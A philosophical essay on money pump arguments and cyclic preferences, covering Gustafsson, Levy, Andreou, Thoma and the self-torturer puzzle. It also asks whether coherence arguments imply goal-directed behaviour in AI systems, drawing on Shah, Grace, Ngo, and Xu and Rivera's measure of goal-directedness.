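In 2013, before he wrote his book, Gustafsson took a similar view of money pumps. As Levy explains, he argued that the series of offers was a dramatic device the argument didn't need. A single choice from all three contracts is enough, since the candidate will prefer another to whichever they take. With no trades, they can't avoid the problem by noticing a pattern or planning ahead. The argument relies on the assumptions that a rational person doesn't choose an option when they prefer another available one, and that preferences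 between two contracts still apply when there are three.

Levy denies the second assumption. Gustafsson had foreseen part of this objection and replied that we don't need to know which contract the candidate would take, since for each contract there is another they prefer. Levy answers that this reply uses preferences between pairs to judge a choice among three, and whether we can do that is what's in dispute. Maurice could happily choose Rome from among Rome, the mountains and home. Even people without a reason like his may treat an option differently when both of its rivals are available.

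The disagreement depends on what a preference is. If preferring C to A means being disposed to take C when those are the only two contracts, it doesn't determine what the candidate would do if B were also available, and Levy is right. If it means judging C to be better, all things considered, then adding a third contract doesn't change that judgment, and a candidate who takes A is choosing something they think is worse than C. In his book, Gustafsson describes a preference as a disposition to mentally rank prospects when comparing them, which is closer to the second meaning.

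The first assumption is doubtful too. The person with the endless offers also has to choose something they like less than another available option, and we don't call them irrational. Gustafsson accepts that the rule against choosing contrary to one's preferences may hold only when the number of options is finite. His 2013 argument survives this restriction because it involves only three contracts. But if we excuse people from the rule when endless options make it impossible to obey, it is awkward to blame them for breaking it when cyclic preferences also make it impossible to obey.

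In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper argues that a single choice can't reveal a cycle. If Mr. S. chooses once from all three jobs, the job he takes is the one he most prefers. Evidence that he prefers another would have to come from some earlier choice, and then he has made several choices over time. This argument relies on the theory of revealed preference, according to which people's preferences are whatever their choices reveal. Piper finds that theory in the 1955 paper but rejects it herself. Without it, Mr. S. can have all three preferences at once, just as he can have three opinions without voicing any of them.

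Piper also explains how the three preferences contradict one another. Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity he prefers A to C, yet he also prefers C to A. The same reasoning gives a contradiction for each of the other pairs. But this reasoning assumes transitivity. Without that assumption, his three preferences are consistent, just as the rules of rock, paper, scissors are.

Andreou makes a similar complaint about the money pump itself. Many people think it assumes that it is irrational to make choices that leave you with something you like less than an alternative. But someone with cyclic preferences over three contracts must do that whenever all three are available, so the assumption already implies that cycles are irrational, before the dean offers any trades. Defenders of cycles will therefore reject it, and the trades become a complicated distraction. Gustafsson had seen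 this as a reason to prefer the single-choice argument to the money pump, whereas Andreou looks for a less controversial starting point. Unexploitability may be one, because it rules out only paying for nothing, though the example of the woman with the porridge ticket shows that it needs exceptions.

### Bets and beliefs

The symptom view works better in the case Lewis had in mind. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 percent confident that it won't. They think 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.20, they are sure to lose 20 cents, because exactly one ticket pays out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the bookmaker could just as well buy such bets from them, which would give them a sure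 gain, so the loss itself can't be what is wrong. The philosopher Brian Skyrms thinks the fault is that they value the same betting arrangement differently depending on how it is described. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that this turns a fault in beliefs into a fault in preferences, when the beliefs would be faulty even in someone who had no preferences. In his view, beliefs justify certain odds as fair, and if those odds guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the beliefs.

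The gambler can see that the two tickets together are worth exactly $1 without knowing any theory of probability. The candidate has no such check. The nearest equivalent is that they would refuse to swap A directly for A-minus but would make the same exchange in three steps. This is inconsistent only if anyone who accepts each step should accept the whole exchange, which a defender of cycles denies. We also can't simply explain the fault in cyclic preferences by analogy with the fault in the gambler's beliefs, because Ramsey, whom Christensen quotes, explained the fault in such beliefs by saying that they violate the laws of preference, and gave transitivity as an example of those laws.

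### Is acyclicity part of what a preference is?

After *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value*, Davidson compared preference with length. If someone measured three rods and found the first longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first, we would blame the ruler or suspect that a rod had changed. We wouldn't conclude that the lengths were cyclic, because a cyclic quantity wouldn't be length. Davidson thought that preferences likewise make sense only as part of a largely coherent pattern. If Mr. S. seems to have cyclic preferences, he may have misread a contract or changed his mind.

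This view doesn't appeal to exploiters, but it faces a dilemma. If cyclic preferences are impossible, a rule against them is as pointless as a rule against drawing square circles. If they are possible, then the definition of preference doesn't require acyclicity, so it gives no reason to condemn cyclic preferences. Christensen relies on a similar thought about belief, that the laws of probability are interesting as a standard for beliefs only if people can fail to meet it.

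Cyclic preferences seem possible. It is contradictory to say that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob taller than Carl, and Carl taller than Ann, but not to say that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher T. R. Edward discusses cases in which such preferences even look reasonable. In one, from Thoma, someone is choosing among three apartments and cares about their size, view and commute. If she prefers whichever of two apartments is better in two of these respects, her preferences may well be cyclic.

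Davidson's own position suggests that the requirement applies to a person's preferences as a whole, so a few cycles are possible if the rest are orderly. Similarly, a chess player can make one illegal move and still be playing chess, but not if every move is illegal. This explains how people can violate the requirement, but not why a small violation is a fault, since someone whose only cycle is over three contracts still easily counts as having preferences.

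Another possibility is that preferences have a function, as hearts do. A heart that can't pump blood is still a heart, but a defective one. According to Levy, the 2013 argument is that cyclic preferences are defective in this way because they can't produce a stable choice. But the candidate's preferences settle every choice between two contracts, and when all four results are on the desk, they still rule out paying for A. Some people may need no more than that from their preferences.

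The best reply, I think it is fair to say, applies the comparison with length to what a preference is about.

 

John Broome has argued that "better than" is transitive because every comparative is. On this view, betterness can't be cyclic, but people can still have cyclic preferences. If preferring A to B involves judging that A is better than B, at least one of the judgments behind those preferences is mistaken. Similarly, a careless person can believe that rod A is longer than rod B, B is longer than C, and C is longer than A, but no three rods could make all of those beliefs true.

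This reply escapes the dilemma, but it assumes that there are facts about what is better, and that preferences can get them wrong. That is plausible for someone comparing populations, though some philosophers think that even the "better than" relation can be cyclic. It is less plausible for the coffee drinker, who may want the sweeter cup without judging it to be better. An agent that wants things without judging their value could have cyclic preferences without having any mistaken belief about what is better.

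### Does the agent have a reason of its own to mend the cycle?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of artificial intelligence, asks why an agent with cyclic preferences should want to get rid of them. In her example, a person with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings pays a penny for the first of three swaps and ends up with the same kind of slice as before. An observer sees a wasted penny, but to the person it helped buy a series of improvements. Grace asks why the person should treat the loss as a reason to change and ignore the improvements.

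Grace adds an argument that resembles the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They would give $2 for an apple and then sell the apple for $1. By repeating such trades, they could move between any two sums of money without making a trade they minded. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to them, it is worth both one apple and two. Such a person seems to value everything equally, so they could call becoming more coherent an improvement, but they could say the same of becoming less coherent. Grace isn't sure that every incoherent agent is in this position.

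The candidate definitely prefers A to A-minus when comparing them directly. Grace's argument joins many trades into a single comparison, which assumes that indifference is transitive, and an incoherent agent may well deny that. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* suggests a partial answer. It compares a creature that always values red balls twelve times as much as blue ones with a creature that values them inconsistently, and concludes that the two are very similar except that the consistent one is a little less wasteful. Waste gives an agent a reason to change if the agent cares about what it wastes.

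The Upfront Money Pump makes this reason clearer than the pizza example does. The candidate can't see the payment as an improvement, because they start with A and end up with A-minus, which they like less. The table shows what would happen if, before the first offer, they could reverse any one of the three preferences in the cycle for free.

| New preference | What the candidate then does | Result |
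|---|---|---|
| None | Pays the dean to stop | A-minus |
| A over C | Refuses every offer | A |
| B over A | Refuses A-minus and accepts B | B |
| C over B | Refuses A-minus and B, and accepts C | C |

The candidate must judge these results by their current preferences. They prefer both A and C to A-minus, so they would rather give up their preference for C over A, or for B over C, than stay as they are. But the four results are the same options that were on the dean's desk, and they still form a cycle. The uncovered-choice rule permits all three changes and excludes only staying the same. The candidate's own preferences therefore give them a reason to remove the cycle, but don't determine which of the three changes to make.

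Becoming less coherent wouldn't help them, because if they merely stopped minding the loss of $20, they would still end up with A-minus, which they now like less than A. This is the difference Grace was looking for between the two kinds of change, at least for a candidate who expects the dean to use the upfront series.

The candidate's reasons to change their preferences depend on what the dean offers. If he offers only to exchange A for C at no charge, the candidate will get C, which they prefer to A, by leaving their preferences alone. If they learned to prefer A to C, they would turn down the contract they now want, and neither of the other changes would make any difference. The professor on the island will never receive an offer and so has nothing to gain from removing the cycle, even if Gustafsson is right that it is irrational.

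## Does the argument assume that the agent is to be described by its goals?

To take the candidate's money, the dean has to know what the candidate cares about and expect them to choose accordingly. He relies on a goal-directed description, which explains what a system does by the outcomes it expects its actions to have. A doctor's description of the candidate's lungs or a linguist's description of their vowels wouldn't help him decide which contract to offer. The money pump argument therefore seems to assume that the agent is described by its goals, and some critics think that in doing so it assumes its conclusion.

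### A tool for describing systems that predict

In the discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, Dalcy asked why Gustafsson may treat earlier offers as irrelevant. One contributor answered with the modelling claim that acyclic preferences are a useful way to describe systems that bring about outcomes, and thought memory was a distraction. Nobody can pump an agent that never gets another offer, but one can still ask whether to model that agent as having a preference ordering over outcomes. In this view, agents without memory are only a toy case that illustrates the question.

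The contributor's reasoning has roughly four steps:

1. Some systems choose by predicting the effects of their choices.
2. For describing that side of a system, a notion of preference without cycles is much more useful than one that allows them.
3. Money pump arguments have force only for people who already want to describe that side of the system.
4. So they give us a reason to use acyclic preferences for that purpose, and no reason to use them for any other.

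People rarely defend an argument by saying that it works only on those who already share its point of view. The contributor also doesn't explain why acyclic preferences are so much more useful, but one advantage is clear in the case of a satnav. Suppose it has predicted the time and tolls for fifty routes and goes through the list once, comparing each new route with the best so far and keeping the better one. If its preferences form a ranking, it will have the best route after 49 comparisons, whatever the order of the list.

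Suppose the satnav prefers the coast road to the motorway, the motorway to the hill road, and the hill road to the coast road. If it compares the coast road and the motorway first, it keeps the coast road and then drops it for the hill road. If it compares the motorway and the hill road first, it keeps the motorway and then drops it for the coast road. You need to know the order of its list as well as its preferences to predict which road it will choose.

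### Is "achieving things in the world" too loose?

The contributor had described these systems more loosely as trying to achieve things in the world. Another participant thought this phrase made the conclusion look too natural. They took it to mean the much narrower task of picking the option with the highest expected value in a single choice under uncertainty, where the value depends only on the state of the world the agent ends up in.

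In ordinary speech, "agents with goals" also covers people who care about whole histories, like a traveller who keeps flying in a circle because each flight is worth more to her than it costs. If the argument has to allow for such preferences, it rules out much less.

The critic compares the loose phrase to a mathematics course in which students see a dozen successful proofs by induction and no failed attempts. The students come to expect induction to prove anything, and they lose marks in the exam when it doesn't.

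The Upfront Money Pump starts with a candidate whose preferences form a cycle, so it doesn't assume that they form an ordering. The critic therefore goes too far in also saying that money pump arguments simply assume that we should model the agent as having a preference ordering over outcomes, and so can't give us a reason to do it. The Upfront Money Pump does assume that the candidate's preferences are only about contracts and money.

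*On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on Gustafsson's book, says the argument assumes that final outcomes are the right model of what the agent values. The argument needs this assumption even if the exploiter can read the agent's brain and find out what sort of thing it wants. If the exploiter could also control how the agent interprets the trades, it would be no surprise that the agent lost. The essay rejects this model of values but still accepts transitivity, so doubts about how to describe agents don't have to lead to a defence of cycles.

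Another contributor who answered Dalcy is more sceptical about the whole framework. The axioms of expected utility theory cover only a relation between two options at a time, and don't mention a past, a future or decision trees. To apply them to a lifetime of choices, one would have to count every possible future of everything the agent could affect as a separate outcome, and nobody could know which actions lead to which outcomes. The contributor calls this "a spherical cow too far", meaning that it idealises too much. That is a reasonable complaint about a lifetime, but it applies less to the candidate in the dean's office, who has only four possible results to consider.

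### The robot that only twitches

Some people forecast that advanced AI will behave like an expected utility maximiser, and have hoped to infer from this that it should be described by its goals. Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that this doesn't follow, because we can model any behaviour as maximising expected utility.

Shah's proof is short. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define

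U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch, and we assign it a utility of 1 for each step in which it twitches. Over ten steps it gets 10, whereas it would get 9 if it stopped once to recharge its battery, so twitching at every step maximizes its utility. We can construct a utility function in the same way for an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", or one that follows a long list of randomly chosen actions. None of these agents seems to have a goal, and it's hard to see how anyone could exploit them.

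The construction also works for the candidate who pays the dean. If we assign a utility of 1 to paying at the first offer and 0 to refusing, the candidate maximises utility by handing over $20. Anyone who says the candidate has lost something must also assume that the candidate cares about the contract and the money, not the act of paying. That assumption is reasonable, but it comes from what we know about the candidate rather than from the theory.

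Most of the axioms of expected utility theory are about gambles. Shah explains that the theory still tells people how to choose if they already have probabilities for what might happen and consistent preferences among outcomes. But an observer who sees only what an agent does, in a world without chance, learns that it chose one history over the others, and can always rank that history first.

Shah answers the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent by noting that it could contain an excellent model of the world that never affects what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but then the conclusion rests on a fact about the people who build machines, which no coherence theorem implies. Asking what the robot would choose if it had a long time to think doesn't help much either, since one could ask the same about a thermostat or a rock.

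Shah does expect goals in an agent that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple, and simple utility functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour. He changed "imply" to "entail" in the essay's title at Rob Bensinger's suggestion. In everyday speech "imply" often means "make more likely", and Shah was denying only that goals follow logically.

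*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is how much the utility function helps us predict the agent's behavior. Saying "the robot wants to twitch" predicts nothing more than saying "the robot twitches", whereas saying "the satnav wants to get you to the airport by nine" also predicts what it will do if a bridge closes.

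### Money pumps as engineering

One participant in an online exchange finds money pump arguments convincing as arguments about engineering, security and survival. On this reading, they identify properties that an agent's preferences need to remain stable in a hostile environment. Perhaps they don't need to establish what the agent's goals are, or even what it ought to prefer.

This was a reply to a sceptic who thought that a money pump shows only that "something has to go". An agent that keeps paying to go round in a circle could give up its cyclic preferences, but it could also give up its objection to paying, and it isn't obvious why that objection should take precedence. The sceptic accepted that hostile surroundings had probably made human preferences more coherent, but doubted that artificial agents would face the same pressure. They might change themselves in anticipation of it, but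 assuming that they would begs the question.

The defender then suggested that an agent could lose resources without meeting anyone hostile. For example, a robot might be in a room with bowls of apples, bananas and carrots. If it prefers being near the bananas to being near the apples, the carrots to the bananas, and the apples to the carrots, it might walk between them forever. But the defender admitted that this begs the question too, because the robot could come to enjoy walking, and then the energy it used would not be wasted.

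This admission seems to me to concede too much.

 

Suppose the robot's battery lasts for 100 trips between bowls. After 33 full rounds and one more trip, it stops, whether or not it enjoyed the trips. An engineer who wants the robot to keep working can object to this without claiming that the robot has done badly by its own standards.

But acyclic preferences are neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the engineer's standard. A robot that only prefers to walk as much as possible this afternoon also stops after 100 trips. A robot that has the cycle but always recharges when its battery is low can keep going for years. Engineers who use money pumps in this way therefore need to show separately that the cycle would drain something the system needs and that nothing else in its design would prevent this.

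### What a ranking saves

How useful a ranking is as a description depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to predict choices, we can count how many patterns of preference are ruled out by assuming that a person has a ranking. Suppose an observer wants to predict what someone would choose from any two of ten jobs, and the person is never indifferent or undecided. There are 45 pairs, and either job in a pair could be preferred, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns, or about 35 trillion. Only 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 of them are rankings.

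A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one of the 35 trillion patterns takes 45 bits, one for each pair. If the observer knows that the pattern is a ranking, about 22 bits are enough. The saving grows quickly with the number of outcomes.

| Outcomes | Pairs, and so bits for any pattern | Possible rankings | Bits for a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 6.9 |
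| 10 | 45 | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| 20 | 190 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61.1 |

With three outcomes, an observer learns little from finding that a person's choices fit a ranking, because six of the eight possible patterns are rankings and the other two are cycles. With ten, a pattern picked at random has only about one chance in 9.7 million of being a ranking, so if all 45 of a person's choices fit one, the observer has learned something substantial about that person. Shah's construction fits every pattern equally well, so the observer learns nothing from the fact that it fits.

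niplav, who studies how to repair inconsistent preferences, draws them as arrows between outcomes and gets a larger total. That count also includes pairs with no arrow, pairs with arrows in both directions, and arrows from an outcome to itself. For ten outcomes it comes to 2¹⁰⁰ possible diagrams, but the number of strict rankings is still 3,628,800.

A ranking also predicts choices from larger menus. Ten jobs can make up 1,013 different menus of two or more, and if someone always takes the highest-ranked job on offer, the same 22 bits describe their choices from all of them. Listing an arbitrary choice from every menu would take about 2,290 bits. These predictions can be wrong. Levy pointed out that people may treat an option differently when a third one is available, and an observer who finds that they do has a reason to drop the ranking.

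Few people's choices will fit a ranking perfectly. niplav's repair method looks for the ranking that requires the fewest changes to the arrows, and an observer could record that ranking along with a list of exceptions. One exception among the 45 pairs adds about 5.5 bits, for a total of 27.3. Six exceptions bring the total to 44.8, and recording the number of exceptions takes more bits, so at that point it is simpler to list all the pairs.

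### When a cycle predicts better

A single ranking doesn't simplify the description of an agent's choices if it gets those choices wrong. The person discussed earlier prefers whichever of two apartments is better in two of three respects: size, view and commute. Her choices may contain many cycles, in which case any single ranking will get some of her choices wrong. An observer who knows her rule can predict all her choices from three rankings of the apartments, one for each respect.

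For ten apartments, the three rankings take more bits than the list of pairs, 65 compared with 45. For a hundred apartments, they take far fewer, about 1,574 compared with 4,950. The observer can also predict how she will compare a new apartment with the others after learning its size, view and commute. So a model that allows cycles can be compact and predict well, provided it describes how the cycles arise.

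An occasional cycle in someone's choices is much weaker evidence. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, but carelessly picks the wrong option one time in ten. In three pairwise choices, a cycle appears if only the choice between A and C goes wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1 percent. It also appears if only the other two choices go wrong, which adds 0.9 percent. So about one set of three choices in eleven will look cyclic even though the person's preferences are not. According to niplav, a neural network that Kirchner used in 2022 could recover an ordering even when a tenth of the comparisons were noise.

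If the same cycle keeps appearing, carelessness is a poor explanation, because it has an 8.1 percent chance of producing the cycle in one set of choices and less than a 1 percent chance of producing it in two separate sets. The dean should then stop looking for the candidate's "true" ranking and use the cycle, which predicts their trades correctly.

A model may also predict choices well without accurately describing what produces them. In a comment on Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares expected utility to the health points of computer game characters. A character dies when its points run out, and one could prove theorems about why more points are better. People also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that anyone knows what a real person's health points are.

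Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a doctor deciding which patients to treat first would be delighted to have such a number. Ngo agreed that it could help there, but wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. Ngo thinks people who design AI systems by thinking about utilities make a similar mistake, because they learn little from utilities about the concepts and desires inside the system. The same distinction applies to acyclicity. The dean may need only a ranking to forecast trades, but a psychologist would learn little from it about how the candidate compares contracts.

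### Measuring how well a goal fits

Davidson thought that something counts as having preferences only if those preferences are largely coherent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance also ties beliefs and desires to patterns in behaviour. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) summarise the idea roughly as the claim that no observer-independent fact makes a system a goal-directed agent, and that we can only ask how well a description in terms of beliefs and desires fits it.

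Several researchers have tried to turn this into a measurement. In 2018 Orseau and colleagues calculated how probable it was that a system was an "agent" with a goal rather than a "device", but tested the method only in small artificial worlds made of grid squares. Xu and Rivera look at a system's policy, the complete rule for what it does in each situation. They ask how much more likely the policy would be if someone had designed it to do well by some set of rewards than if someone had picked it at random.

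For example, a robot in a row of five squares can go left, go right or stay on each of the three middle squares, and can go inward or stay on each end square. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 policies. A reward is then placed on one square, chosen at random. Wherever the reward is, exactly one policy is best, which is to go straight there and stay.

Suppose the robot's policy is to go to the fourth square and stay. Someone who designed the best policy for a reward on a random square would produce this one a fifth of the time, while someone who picked a policy at random would produce it one time in 108. The ratio is 108 / 5 = 21.6, so the robot looks goal-directed. A robot that never moves, or that goes back and forth between two squares forever, has a ratio of zero, because its policy isn't the best one for a reward on any single square.

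In this example only one square has a reward. Xu and Rivera call such rewards sparse, and they think a policy has to look far ahead to score well on them. Shah's utility function is at the other extreme, since it rewards the robot at every step for whatever it was going to do anyway.

Larger environments have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier, a program that estimates the probability p that a policy came from rewards. If both sources are equally common, the ratio is p / (1 − p). They generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each, worked out the best policies for half of them and used random policies for the rest. The most useful clue was how often a policy kept the system in the same state. Policies the classifier rated as more goal-directed did so less often and could reach more other states.

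Xu and Rivera also tested the idea on a language model, Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, some on ten tokens, and some on only one. A classifier that used the models' internal activity correctly ranked them by how sparse their feedback had been, even for models trained on a different set of mathematics problems. This is evidence that sparse feedback leaves a recognisable trace in a model. It does not show whether a model with that trace has goals, and Xu and Rivera describe their results as preliminary.

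We can't use either measure to find out whether goal-directed systems have acyclic preferences, because both define a goal using rewards that add up to a single score. The robot with the three fruit bowls might open doors and walk round chairs to reach the next bowl, but it would score badly if rewarded for being at a particular bowl, because it never stays at one. If it were rewarded for the trips instead, it might score highly, but we would then be describing a robot that cares about journeys rather than where it is.

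A better test for this purpose is whether a system finds a new way to reach the same result when the old way stops working. Xu and Rivera mention related proposals, on which goal-directed systems should adapt to unfamiliar situations. If someone puts a table between the apples and the bananas, the fruit robot walks round it, while the twitching robot keeps twitching. The fruit robot passes this test despite its cycle, so the test doesn't presuppose that agents with goals have acyclic preferences.

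### Circular or conditional?

The argument would be circular if someone used it to prove that intelligent systems have goals. Shah replies to Grace that the argument works if we assume that the agent cares about things and that these things are fairly simple, but that we have then already assumed the agent is goal-directed. Shah adds that we can't safely assume this about every kind of AI, and gives the examples of expert systems, which apply rules that people have written, and the language model GPT-3.

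The assumption is sometimes easy to miss. Shah mentions a talk that seems to derive goals from rationality alone, though the speaker says at one point that the AI has "objects of concern". Omohundro is more explicit, defining an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. AI Impacts likewise finds pressure towards coherence only in systems that are already goal-directed to some small degree.

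The money pump argument is better understood as support for the claim that if an agent chooses for the sake of outcomes, its preferences among those outcomes should be acyclic. This claim is not circular, but it can easily become trivial. If choosing for the sake of outcomes means picking the option with the highest expected value, the agent already ranks its options by number, so its preferences can't be cyclic. If it includes flying in a circle because one enjoys the flights, the claim covers people the money pump argument doesn't apply to.

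Between these extremes are agents that have preferences between outcomes, care about nothing else, and use predictions to decide what to do. This describes the candidate and leaves open whether their preferences form a cycle. The Upfront Money Pump starts from this description and derives that an agent with cyclic preferences would make an avoidable payment, a result that the description doesn't already assume.

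Anyone applying the conditional to a particular system still has to show that the system fits the description. Some utility function will always match the system's behaviour, so finding one isn't enough. They also have to defend the argument's other premises, such as decision-tree separability. Describing the candidate by their goals lets us predict that they will pay $20, but doesn't by itself make the payment irrational.

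An agent can also comply with a conditional requirement in more than one way. A person still at breakfast at a quarter to nine is violating the advice "If you want to catch the nine o'clock train, leave by half past eight", but can stop violating it by deciding not to travel. Similarly, the candidate could comply by giving up one of the three preferences in the cycle, or by coming to care about something besides contracts and money.

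Gustafsson wants a requirement that is harder to escape. It applies to every agent with preferences, and the candidate can't avoid it by caring, for its own sake, about whether they could have kept A. Applying only to agents with preferences doesn't weaken the requirement, just as a rule against contradictory beliefs is no weaker for applying only to things that have beliefs. The requirement also allows someone to enjoy an hour of haggling enough to think it worth $20. But a candidate who finds the dean tedious can't start enjoying the haggling at will, and will have to give up at least one of the cyclic preferences to comply.

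## If an agent has goals, does it also need an ordering of preferences?

The candidate's cycle comes from weighing two goals against each other, a high rank and a good salary. Someone who cared only about rank would order the contracts A, B, C, and someone who cared only about salary would order them C, B, A. So an agent can lack an ordering of preferences even when each of its goals ranks the options without a cycle. Whether it needs an ordering depends on what rationality requires of agents with several goals.

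### One goal

Suppose a beekeeper's only goal is to get as much honey as possible. She prefers 30 kilos to 20, and 20 to 10. Her preferences can't form a cycle because she ranks harvests by weight, and we don't need a money pump argument to show this. The same is true of any agent with a single goal that it can measure.

The case is harder when she doesn't know how much honey she will get. Suppose she can put her hives in one of three valleys, and each valley has three equally likely harvests.

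| Valley | Possible harvests in kilos | Average |
|---|---|---|
| North | 20, 40, 90 | 50 |
| East | 10, 60, 80 | 50 |
| West | 30, 50, 70 | 50 |

If the harvests are independent, there are nine equally likely ways to pair one from the north with one from the east, and the north gives more honey in five of them. The east likewise has a five-in-nine chance of beating the west, and the west has a five-in-nine chance of beating the north. A beekeeper who prefers whichever valley is more likely to give more honey therefore has cyclic preferences among the valleys, though not among harvests. One who goes by the average harvest instead is indifferent between all three valleys. Wanting honey determines which harvests a beekeeper prefers, but not how she should compare risks.

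### Three goals

An agent with several goals can have cyclic preferences even when nothing is uncertain. The woman in the earlier apartment example has three goals, and she prefers whichever of two apartments is better on two of them. Apartment A is the largest, followed by B and then C. B has the best view, followed by C and then A. C has the shortest commute, followed by A and then B. She therefore prefers A to B for its size and commute, B to C for its size and view, and C to A for its view and commute.

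She has three goals and a definite way to trade them off, and she never prefers an apartment that is worse in every respect. Economists usually require more than this. Chapman explains in *Rational choice and categorical reason* that their theory may not prescribe any particular end, but it describes what it is to have a consistent set of ends that someone could maximise. Ends that produce a cycle leave her with no best choice. In a review of *Choosing Well*, Adler (2025) describes a "classical model" on which preferences are rational exactly when they are complete and transitive.

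This mostly restates the demand for an ordering. A better criticism of her rule is that it wastes information. Suppose the rents are equal and she knows what each feature is worth to her per month.

| | Apartment A | Apartment B | Apartment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| View | $0 | $280 | $50 |
| Commute | $150 | $0 | $200 |
| Total | $450 | $480 | $350 |

A's size is worth $100 more to her than B's, and its commute $150 more, but B's view is worth $280 more. By counting goals, she treats a small advantage as equal to a large one. If she has figures like these, she serves her goals better by adding them up, and the totals give her an ordering.

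Perhaps she has no such figures. She may be sure that B has a better view than C without knowing how much better, or how much floor space the difference is worth. She could then decide to prefer one apartment to another only if it is better in every respect. She would have preferential gaps between all three apartments, but no cycle.

An agent with many goals could require only that more than two thirds of them favour one option over another. If its preferences formed a cycle of three options, each preference would lack the support of fewer than a third of the goals, so at least one goal would support all three. That goal would have to rank the options in a circle, which is impossible if each goal gives an ordering. So an agent can avoid three-way cycles without having a complete ordering. But this rule can leave it with no preference between two options. A woman who has to sign a lease today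 may find it more useful to prefer whichever option more of her goals favour.

### The self-torturer

The man with the electrical device, from Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), has only two goals, money and comfort, and his preferences seem even more reasonable than hers. At the start of each week, he may try out and compare different settings before he decides whether to move up one setting for good and collect another $10,000.

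Each week the next setting feels no different and pays more, so his reason to move up seems as good in week 600 as in week 1. But the trials show him that settings far apart do feel different, and White (2017) notes that at setting 1,000 he would give back all the money to turn the device off. His preferences therefore form a cycle through all 1,001 settings.

Quinn thought most people are like this man in one way or another, since they like to eat but also care about their appearance. In *Choosing Well*, Andreou adds the examples of people who save too little and societies that ruin their environment by steps that each seem trivial.

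Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, compare the self-torturer with a man who has amnesia. At each step, the man with amnesia has forgotten the earlier steps, reasonably believes that an accident caused his pain, and expects no further offers. He takes the money every time and ends up in agony, yet he seems to have chosen rationally. The self-torturer, who knows about the whole series, does not seem to have chosen rationally, although each of his choices involves the same money and the same pain. Any solution to the puzzle has to explain why that knowledge matters.

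### Good settings and terrible ones

Andreou accepts the man's preferences as they are. She thinks that difficult choices can give even rational people disorderly preferences, and that rationality wouldn't be much help if it only worked for people whose preferences were already orderly.

Her solution, in the chapter *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, relies on two kinds of judgment. Relational judgments compare options, as preferences do. Categorial judgments place a single option in a category such as terrible, good or great. The man may judge a setting with mild discomfort and a decent fortune to be great, and setting 1,000 to be terrible. Andreou thinks that, unless something unexpected happens, a series of choices shouldn't leave him in a worse category than he could have reached. So he has to stop somewhere in the great range, even though he will prefer to take one more step.

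The categories have vague boundaries. If a single step took him from a clearly great setting to one that clearly wasn't, he would presumably prefer not to take it, and his preferences would no longer form a cycle. So a rule about categories can't help him if he applies it to one step at a time. He has to apply it to the whole series, which is why it matters that he knows about the series.

Categories are less useful to the dean's candidate, who may think that all three contracts are good and that paying $20 for one of them doesn't change this. For such cases, Andreou has a separate principle that rules out A-minus: it is irrational to end up with an option that is the same as another available one but worse in one respect.

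Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, doubts that the man could follow Andreou's advice, because trying a setting briefly doesn't show him what it would be like to live for years with that pain and more money than he has ever had. Budolfson advises him to continue until he can tell he has passed the best point, and then stop. He also objects that Andreou permits the man to stop early in the great range, before he could know that he had reached it. This is a fair point about what the man can know, but as Budolfson says, it applies to nearly everyone's advice about the puzzle.

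### Preferences as summaries

Thoma thinks the uncovered-choice rule can fill the same role as Andreou's categories, but she has other reasons to doubt that rationality consists in serving one's preferences.

First, people usually form a preference near the end of their deliberation. The candidate starts with a liking for rank and a liking for money, which Thoma calls partial attitudes, and has to combine these into a single judgment before preferring contract C to contract A. They can make mistakes when they combine these attitudes.

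Her second reason concerns options that are worse in one respect and better in none. Suppose the candidate came to prefer A-minus to A, although they dislike losing money and see nothing good about the payment. If rationality were only a matter of satisfying preferences, they would have to pay the $20. Thoma thinks they should keep it, because the preference misrepresents what they care about.

Thoma's third reason, which she calls weak, draws on the work of economists who study how to help people choose better without restricting their options. To find out what a person really wants, these economists "purify" the preferences that the person's choices reveal, treating some of them as mistakes by that person's own standards. This makes sense only if those standards are distinct from the preferences.

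The same reasons count against Andreou's categories. Someone could carelessly judge A-minus great and A merely good. Thoma concludes that rationality depends on partial attitudes, and that both preferences and categories are useful but fallible summaries of them.

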